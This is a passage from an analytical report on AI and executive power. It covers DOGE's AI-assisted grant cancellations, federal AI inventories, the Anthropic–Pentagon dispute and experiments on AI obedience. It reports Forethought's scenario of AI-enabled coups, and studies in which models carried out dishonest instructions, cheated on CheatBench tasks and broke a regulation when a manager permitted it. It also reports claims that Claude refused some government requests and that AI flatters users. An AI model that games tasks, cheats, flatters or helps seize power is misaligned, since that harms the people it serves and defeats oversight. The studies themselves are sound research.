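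Two people approved the lists and sent the notices, so execution was not automated in this case either. McMahon did not deny that an elected government can change what it funds, and her order leaves the agency free to end grants on lawful, individual grounds.

### Staff emails and shared records

The evidence for DOGE's use of AI on federal employees is much weaker. Rozenshtein (2025), in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, said that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify replies to a January 2025 email that offered staff deferred resignation. He said that when DOGE later asked employees to list their week's accomplishments, it used AI to assess whether their work was critical to the agency's mission. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, said in December 2025 that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far DOGE had got. No dismissal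 is known to have been based on the software's assessment.

Trump also made it easier to combine the records that such software could analyse. His executive order of 20 March 2025, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, told agencies to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, as far as the law allowed, and to share data with each other. Agencies that compare records can catch people who claim the same benefit twice. But keeping databases separate gives officials a chance to refuse requests for records. Nixon's aides had to ask someone at the tax agency for a person's file, a step that direct White House access would remove.

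### What agencies report

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, told agencies to adopt AI faster in a memorandum titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (cited in the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, 2026). The memorandum requires agencies to publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year and to meet minimum risk management standards for uses it classes as "high-impact".

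The lists and the wish to use more AI both predate this administration. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* traces the lists to an order from Trump's first term and describes adoption as a goal Biden shared.

OMB's combined list for 2025, published in 2026, contains 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase over the previous year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase because it starts from a higher figure for 2024. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of these uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Most of the others were still in preparation, and agencies had retired about 9% of the total.

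These totals are a poor measure of how much government work AI does. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects it had previously left out. An entry may be a chatbot that summarises documents or a system that affects thousands of people's benefits. The OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where secrecy already makes abuse hard to discover.

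The lists also go out of date quickly. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer later said it had approved 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau had completed none of the required risk measures for the nine high-impact uses it had disclosed as deployed. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, missed OMB's April deadline for completing them.

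Much of the AI already in use helps agencies do work that Congress gave them. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, uses some 250 models daily to flag suspicious bills. The agency has about 500 fraud investigators and receives 4 to 5 million claims a day, which is why it relies on the models. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a system that supports decisions on claims helped cut the average processing time from 141 days to 81, although a veterans' group told Congress that quality should matter more than speed.

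None of these examples shows the White House using AI to impose the president's views. They do show staff cuts making human review harder to maintain, so an agency can lose that check without anyone deciding to remove it. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology official said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

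### The argument for a more powerful presidency

Rozenshtein predicts that AI will strengthen presidents in five ways. Four of them increase what a president can do: more frequent emergencies caused by AI-assisted attacks, automated enforcement of the law, personalised government propaganda, and military systems too secret and too fast for Congress to oversee. The fifth is tighter control over the executive branch.

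Agencies have never had the staff to pursue every offence, so officials choose which cases to pursue. In Rozenshtein's example of automated enforcement, a president could order a system that finds everybody who has overstayed a visa and opens a case against each of them. He thinks courts might well accept this, since it would treat identical violations identically and carry out the law Congress wrote. But Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases, so penalising every violation would be harsher than it intended. An official's right to refuse unlawful orders would not help, because the order would be lawful.

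The argument about control has four parts. Presidents' dependence on staff has limited them more than the law has. AI can do a growing share of the staff's work. It will obey whoever directs it unless somebody designs it not to. It can also apply the president's preferences to decisions that no president has time to consider.

### How much staff limit presidents

According to Rozenshtein, the limits on presidential power have always been practical rather than constitutional. Nearly three million employees make more decisions than one person can supervise, and some employees delay orders or quietly resist them. He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

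Truman made that remark in 1952, the year his staff carried out his order to seize the steel mills and the Supreme Court stopped him. Nixon was checked by both officials at the tax agency and the courts. Rozenshtein therefore probably overstates his case when he says "always", but his conclusion does not depend on that word. If presidents' dependence on staff restrains them at all, AI that reduces this dependence will also reduce the restraint.

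Some of the slack Rozenshtein describes comes from officials not knowing what the president wants, rather than from resistance. An AI system that gave them this information would make the government more responsive without overriding anyone's objection.

### How much of the work AI can do

Most executive branch actions are decisions on individual cases, in areas such as benefits, immigration and taxes. Rozenshtein thinks this work is the easiest to automate. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he tells the law professor Jack Goldsmith that building a model to score every asylum application would not be "rocket science".

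Goldsmith was very sceptical that the government had the competence to automate on a large scale within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agreed that it could not do so everywhere. AI models have improved considerably since they spoke, but agencies still need people who can connect a model to old databases, test it and correct its mistakes. A president who shrinks the bureaucracy to control it may lose these people. Congress's auditors found that the Internal Revenue Service had lost 63 employees who worked on AI because of staff cuts, according to FedTech.

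Those technicians could also refuse an order or report it, as Treasury officials did. But there would be fewer of them than the officials they replaced, and a president could more easily choose them for their loyalty.

An administration with little technical capacity can use AI to close programmes long before it can use AI to run them. Fox used a spreadsheet and a commercial chatbot to cancel more than 1,400 grants in a few weeks. Running the humanities programme well would have required people who understood Roman law and conservation.

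Goldsmith also objected that departments do more than carry out instructions. When officials from several agencies discuss a proposal, they bring up facts that the president did not know, and he may change his mind. A model that predicts his opinion from past speeches would leave out this discussion. Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows whether AI could do this work too, and warned against assuming that people have some ability that machines can never acquire. He may be right about the analysis, but a model built to predict what the president already thinks is not designed to tell him that he is wrong, however capable it is.

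### Whether government AI would obey

Rozenshtein and other legal scholars, writing in Lawfare, expect agencies to optimise their AI systems for obedience unless the law requires something else.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, cyberattacks and weapons design, and robots that can replace soldiers. In this scenario, a leader who controlled enough of these machines could seize power without human soldiers or officials, and could later discard any allies who had helped.

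Forethought wrote that this would take AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. It does not expect AI systems to be completely loyal to one leader by default, because lawyers, officers and the public would press for systems that follow the law, especially in the armed forces. But it worries that a leader could overcome that pressure. In one of its scenarios, a popular president demands that AI throughout the executive branch put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him continue.

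Whether a government AI system obeys therefore depends on choices that governments and suppliers have yet to make. Commercial models come with their makers' rules, and researchers have begun to measure how often the models carry out improper instructions. A government that dislikes those rules can look for another model. Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama 2, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The FBI builds its applications so that it can switch models, which its AI chief called "plug and play". She was describing a way to keep up with a changing market, but it would also give a supplier less leverage to refuse a request.

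Obedient software can also fail to do what the person directing it wants. When Goldsmith asked whether Rozenshtein was assuming developers had solved this problem, Rozenshtein said he was assuming only that AI would follow a president's wishes more closely than employees do. That is a low standard if employees are as independent as he believes. But one error in a shared model could affect every agency at once, whereas individual officials tend to make different mistakes.

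### One set of preferences for every decision

Rozenshtein imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to consult it before they acted, for example on a wetlands permit or an organic food label. A White House aide would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and use his reactions to correct it. A president who now has time for only 20 or 30 issues could then have an "opinion" on every issue.

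Goldsmith used a military example to test whether a model could predict what a president wants. In September 2025 US forces attacked a boat suspected of smuggling drugs and then struck it a second time. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved it if he had expected no bad publicity. If people who study the presidency cannot agree on what a president wanted, a model trained on his public remarks may do no better. Rozenshtein accepted that Trump's preferences are unstable. He thought such a model would be most useful for minor decisions, which no political appointee has time to check.

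The president would never have had a view on most of those minor decisions, so the model would have to generate one. Whoever chose its training data and corrected its answers would then exercise power in the president's name. This weakens the claim that such a system makes government more democratic, since voters did not choose that person either.

Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president might prefer several models, each trained on the views of a trusted expert such as the defence secretary. This would preserve some delegation but little independence, because the president can dismiss a defence secretary at will and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the heads of most independent agencies too.

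In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein. He expects the larger change to come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office, not from sending the president's opinions down. He imagines a set of AI agents, perhaps one for each department, that read classified and public data and advise the president through one screen. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, John F. Kennedy could have asked such a system to assess his advisers' proposals.

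Such a model would leave the staff in place but make the president depend less on what they choose to tell him. This could help him catch officials who hide mistakes. It could also isolate him, because AI systems tend to flatter their users. DiNapoli warns of an echo chamber at the top of government.

Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says do not legally bind the president. He finds firmer limits in the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches would still apply to the data. Some decisions, such as whether to sign a bill, belong to the president personally, and government lawyers have long held that he cannot delegate them. A president who approved whatever the model recommended might break that rule, but an outsider would struggle to prove that he had not thought about the decision.

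The Presidential Records Act could require the White House to keep some of the prompts given to an AI system and its answers. DiNapoli adds that Congress could make this a condition of funding the system. Complete logs would show what a president asked and what the model advised, which is more than anyone can recover from an unrecorded conversation with an aide. But they would rarely help stop an order in time, because presidents can claim executive privilege over their deliberations and the public normally can't see the records until years after a president leaves office.

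### Resistance, exposure, time and attribution

The Lawfare article predicts that if AI agents replaced officials, existing checks would probably weaken in four ways: orders would meet less resistance, fewer scandals would be exposed, courts would have less time to act, and acts would be harder to trace to the government. Each problem already appeared in some form at the NEH, where it is possible to see how much of it the software caused.

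When McDonald resisted, it was Fox and Cavanaugh who overruled him, not ChatGPT, and he deferred because he believed they had the authority to decide. They could safely ignore him because they did not need his staff to assess the grants or send the letters. They used AI for part of that work and an ordinary mass email for the rest.

The scholars credit employees with exposing the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, but they expect the government to build AI agents that keep its secrets. Two NEH officials told grant recipients that DOGE was responsible, but nobody outside the small DOGE team seems to have known about its use of ChatGPT, so nobody at the agency could reveal it. The lawsuit uncovered it much later.

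Fox's spreadsheets were excellent evidence because they preserved the descriptions he had submitted and the answers he had received. Aides discussing the grants in person would have left far less of a record. So AI can reduce the number of potential witnesses and still leave a court with a fuller record, provided the court can force the government to hand it over, as McMahon had to do.

The humanities case supports the scholars' prediction about timing. The grant cancellations came three weeks after DOGE's first meeting with the agency, and the final judgment took more than a year. An AI agent with access to the grants system could have made the cancellations on the afternoon of that first meeting. Courts can order the government to pay people back, but McMahon pointed out that money could not repair all the damage to research that had stopped.

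Attribution may become harder when agents act online. In the scholars' example, investigators might never learn that a government system had attacked a rival politician's computer. In the humanities case, the recipients at least knew that the government had cancelled their grants. The confusion, which people created without help from AI, was over who in the government had decided, because the letters carried McDonald's name and the government's lawyers maintained that the decision was his.

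### Finding disloyal officials

AI can also make officials less able to refuse orders, even if none of them are replaced. Maria Nagawa, a political scientist at Stanford, notes in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that politicians cannot fully observe what their officials think or do, which gives officials room to resist abuses of power. Nagawa argues that AI is closing this information gap, because governments collect more data on their own staff and can now combine records that used to sit in separate systems. Leaders with little respect for democratic limits can then identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

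Malek's aides checked the politics of a few dozen officials in 1971, and researchers have since matched personnel files with voter registrations in bulk. Language models add the ability to read what officials write. Rozenshtein notes that a model able to judge whether someone's work is essential could also look for signs of dissent, and that federal employees have little legal privacy in their work messages.

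Such a system would make many mistakes. An official who warns that a plan is illegal may be trying to help the president avoid losing in court, but a model could easily classify the warning as opposition, and it would miss a careful opponent who kept quiet. A leader who mainly wants to discourage dissent may not care much about accuracy, though, since officials who know that software scans their emails have a reason to stop putting objections in writing. Schedule Policy/Career makes the threat more serious for the officials it covers, because their agencies can dismiss them at will.

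Managers also have legitimate reasons to monitor work. A minister cannot correct an official for shelving a lawful instruction without knowing about it. The NEH's chair would have benefited from a record of what Fox was doing. Nagawa proposes updating the laws that protect officials' autonomy to account for large-scale data, rather than stopping governments from learning what their staff do.

### Control by an elected president

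Goldsmith raised the democratic objection with Rozenshtein. Presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to impose their will on the bureaucracy. Goldsmith asked why the result should be called a dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law.

Rozenshtein replied that the condition about obeying the law was "doing a lot of work", because nobody is sure how to build a system that meets it or whether Congress would require one. He also warned that policy could swing widely from one administration to the next. Goldsmith's objection is still a good one against valuing friction for its own sake. For example, a president who campaigned on faster asylum decisions can fairly complain if officials take years to make them.

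The issue does not divide neatly between left and right. Many American conservatives support unitary executive theory and distrust career officials, so they have reason to welcome a tool that makes presidential control practical. Conservatives who fear concentrated power have reason to oppose it. Justice Gorsuch expressed a similar fear in *Slaughter*, though he voted to let presidents dismiss the heads of agencies. Rozenshtein asks each side to imagine its opponents using the same tool. One administration could set an asylum model to reject almost everyone, and the next could set the same model to accept almost everyone.

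## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026

An administration that wants AI to carry out its orders usually has to get a model from a company, which may attach conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two conditions from its terms for the US defence department. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since issued opposite rulings on that label.

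### The contract and the two restrictions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

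Pentagon officials did not treat these limits as a danger at first. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of its own restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

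From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. He described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

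Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. The 1950 law lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

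Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

### The ban and the paperwork

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

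Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page risk memo on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to the email, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, the Pentagon wanted only one more change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The remaining dispute was about domestic surveillance. The original wording could have required a law that specifically allowed a particular use, while the replacement might have allowed any use that no law forbade.

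### Who should set the limits

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Joel Thayer makes the argument more carefully in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can tighten surveillance law, but the public cannot remove Amodei. Another supplier could use the same power to obstruct a war that most voters supported.

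The Pentagon also had a practical worry, because a commander needs to know beforehand whether software will follow instructions. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative site PJ Media, reports that the appeal record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

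Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Suppose an agency lawfully obtains location records for millions of people. Its analysts could study only a few people, but an AI system could profile everyone without breaking any rule. Rozenshtein's example of automated visa enforcement raises the same problem. A promise to obey the law is a weak safeguard if the law relied on a shortage of staff to limit what agencies could do. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

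Anthropic's argument about weapons was more technical. The company had trained and tested Claude, and did not believe the model was reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause.

The weapons argument is easier to reconcile with democratic control than the surveillance argument, because a manufacturer can reasonably say what its product is unfit to do, while the surveillance argument relies on a company to fill a gap that Congress has left. But Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which weakens the charge that he wanted a veto. A company that the government can easily replace can only decline to take part. Refusal by a company the government could not replace would be a much stronger check, but it would also strengthen the complaint about unelected executives.

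### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code concerns national security systems, and section 4713 of the procurement code is part of a 2018 act on supply chain security.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
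| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Interim ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

In its interim ruling, the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as MeriTalk reported, against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

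Lin examined the evidence of danger in more detail. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal from the government, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

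Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. They had recorded no supply chain concern in years of working with the company until the dispute reached the press, and Michael was still seeking a deal with Anthropic after calling it "hostile". Lin ruled that the government violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott by contractors. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she cancelled the section 3252 designation and made her March injunction permanent.

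The D.C. Circuit did not think the Pentagon needed to show bad faith under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that future restrictions would block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because it attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to the company's public statements.

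Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of a security risk better. A buyer can decide that a product is unsuitable without proving malice, but it can normally just buy something else. The majority's interpretation also lets the Pentagon bar other contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work, even if the supplier has been open about its limits from the start.

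On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

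The section 4713 designation therefore remains in force going into December 2026. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but Lin's injunction prevents the government from enforcing Trump's ban across other agencies.

Neither court gave suppliers a right to keep a government contract while refusing its terms. Lin repeatedly said that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and lawfully stop dealing with Anthropic. She protected the company's freedom to argue about the terms in public without much wider penalties.

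### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage terms, including the two prohibitions, and could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. If officials had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak.

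Even asking about a military use of Claude could create distrust. An Anthropic executive apparently questioned Claude's part in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, but still listed the episode among his reasons for distrust.

Anthropic's power to refuse mostly applied to the next contract and the next model. Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software, so each improvement requires a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. An administration satisfied with the version it already had could keep running it, whatever the contract said. Rules trained into a model are a separate safeguard, because they can affect its answers after delivery.

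Anthropic also refused a contract term rather than a particular order, so nobody can say whether it prevented an abuse. Johnnie Walters, by contrast, knew which audits he was declining to carry out. Anthropic's refusal did lead to public debate about the Pentagon's terms, much as Elliot Richardson's resignation drew attention to Nixon's attempt to remove a prosecutor.

### Rival suppliers and substitute models

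At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was describing a competitor's contract on the day he lost his own, so his judgment is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. But Hegseth's January policy required AI contracts to allow any lawful use, so a supplier could offer technical safeguards but could not forbid a lawful use.

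Some employees of Anthropic's rivals took its side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a supporting brief from OpenAI and Google staff, who signed in a personal capacity, and another from four technology trade associations. Their support may have helped in court, but it did not prevent the Pentagon from having a replacement. That would have required every company with a comparable model to refuse the same term.

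Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. On the day of Trump's announcement, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. A company that used Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. These agencies could manage without Claude, at least for a while, but the speed of the switch does not show how well the replacements worked. Lin's first injunction came a month later.

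Removing Anthropic's products from military systems took longer. Replacing software inside a classified system involves more testing than blocking a website. On 5 March the Pentagon told its staff to finish the removal within 180 days, by 1 September. It had apparently not finished by 25 September, since ETV Bharat reported that the D.C. Circuit's ruling allowed the removal to continue.

The government also kept seeking Anthropic's newest technology. In April Amodei held what his company called constructive talks at the White House about Mythos, a more powerful model that Anthropic had begun sharing for cyber defence. According to press reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Officials evidently valued Mythos enough to deal with a supplier they had called a threat. Anthropic offered the model to government partners, though withholding it might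 have given the company more leverage.

The government would depend much less on its suppliers if it used a model with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because the maker could not withdraw it, just as Meta could not have withdrawn Llama 2 from DOGE. The government might have to accept lower performance if the best models are not available in this form, but an older model may be good enough for sorting millions of records or matching names to a list. Supplier refusal is therefore likely to be a weaker check on simple surveillance than on tasks that only one or two companies' models can perform.

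### Commercial pressure and the Fable suspension

The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the Pentagon's actions. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The government responded that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that agencies had not terminated its contracts. Lin attributed this to her injunction, which had kept the measures from taking full effect.

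Like Weber's officials with private means, Anthropic could risk refusing because it had commercial customers and could pay for two lawsuits. A smaller supplier that relied on defence contracts would find it much harder to refuse, even if it expected to win in court six months later.

The administration used a different power against Anthropic in June 2026. It restricted the new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models through export controls, saying they were a national security concern because their safeguards could be bypassed, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. The newsletter Nonzero describes Fable as essentially Mythos with more safeguards, and reports that the restrictions took Fable off the market shortly after its public release. The administration lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with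 Anthropic.

The legal basis for the restriction is less clear. Export controls normally restrict the supply of technology to other countries and to foreign nationals, so they are an unusual reason for American customers to lose access to an American product. Nonzero called this use of export controls "dubious" and complained in early July that Anthropic's written assurances to the government were still secret. Anthropic settled the matter without a court ruling on whether the restriction was lawful. OpenAI then accepted a government delay to its GPT-5.6 model without protest.

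Officials' stated reason for suspending Fable was that the model's restrictions were too easy to get around, which was almost the reverse of the Pentagon's complaint. Nonzero criticised Trump's methods but argued that caution might be justified, because a user who defeated Fable's safeguards could get help making a biological weapon. The timing alone does not prove that the suspension was a reprisal for the Pentagon dispute.

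Still, the suspension gives suppliers another reason to avoid a fight. A procurement ban takes away a company's government customers and perhaps some contractors, whereas a restriction on release can stop it from selling its main product to anyone. A company may settle within weeks instead of spending months in court. During the Fable suspension, the government had access to Mythos while the public could use neither model, so the executive kept a capability it was denying to others.

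### Rules on refusal since the dispute

Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy leaves suppliers little room to negotiate a restriction like Anthropic's. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier to insist on one, at least while it stands. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such reports could help Congress learn about failures, but a duty to report incidents would not give suppliers the right to refuse a use.

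Congress could also settle the surveillance dispute by limiting how agencies use AI to analyse Americans' data. That would address Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date, and the limit would come from elected legislators, as the government says it should. It would also apply to agencies' use of any supplier's model, including one the government had downloaded and could run without anyone's permission.

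## Experiments on whether AI systems refuse improper instructions

A supplier that cannot see how a government uses its model can still train the model to refuse some instructions. If that training worked reliably, it could replace part of the resistance that officials such as Johnnie Walters once provided. Researchers have begun to measure how reliably it works, usually with small tasks in which a model can cheat, break a rule or help someone take power.

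### People and machines given the same instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments and provides the most direct comparison of people and AI models. The experiments used two standard tests of honesty. In the die-roll task, a person sees ten rolls in private and reports each result, earning one US cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, up to six cents for a 6. In the tax task, people earn money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount goes to the Red Cross. They keep whatever they do not declare.

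Volunteers acting as principals wrote instructions, in ordinary language, for an agent who would do the reporting for them. The researchers gave these instructions to other volunteers and to AI models. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the principal wanted, so refusing cost them money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, gives the share of fully dishonest instructions that each group carried out:

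| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 both followed more than 96% of the honest instructions. The gap between them on dishonest instructions remained when the researchers gave each group the instructions meant for the other, so it did not come from the way principals addressed machines. Other models behaved much like GPT-4. In a further die-roll test, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of fully dishonest requests, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Across both tasks, the models' compliance ranged from 58% to 98%.

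Köbis and colleagues then tried three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the principal's message. The ban worked best, but only at the end of the principal's message, and even there it did not usually end the cheating. This is discouraging for government use because the ban has to name the particular abuse in advance, and a leader who wants something improper will not add a ban to the order.

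The experiments also found that principals were less honest when they delegated to a machine. About 95% of people reported honestly when they did the die-roll task themselves, but only 12 to 16% chose honesty when they could instead set a machine's dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them get a dishonest result without asking for one. Pressure from ministers can have the same effect on human staff, as the pressure for savings did in Robodebt, but an official who responds to it at least has to work out the dishonest method and live with having used it.

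The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. Real officials may well comply more often than the human volunteers did, because the volunteers risked only a few cents and had no boss or career to protect.

The closest recent evidence concerns agents that cheat without anyone asking them to. *CheatBench* (2026) gave nine agents tasks that they could complete by gaming the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 11.2% of cases, GPT-6 Sol in 71.9% and Grok 4.7 in 77.9%. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and one model cheated more often when asked for its own work.

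### A manager's permission

An unlawful order often comes with an assurance that somebody senior has approved it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how AI agents respond to such approval. They gave twelve models the role of a company's purchasing assistant and told them about a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. The assistant's general instructions stressed low costs and quick delivery.

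The twelve models chose a certified supplier in 43.5% to 89.5% of trials, depending on the model. When the regulation was worded as a command with no mention of a penalty, ten of them obeyed it every time. Mentioning a small and unlikely fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because the model treated the fine as a price worth paying.

A manager's blanket permission to use any supplier had a larger effect. Okamoto and colleagues tested it with each model at four levels of enforcement, and compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations. A board policy of minimising costs reduced compliance even more. No manager or board can set aside a state regulation, but the trials were an imperfect test of lawbreaking because they described the regulation neutrally instead of as a command, so a model could have thought it left some discretion. The researchers also ran each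 combination only 25 times, and the twelve models did not include the strongest from Anthropic or OpenAI.

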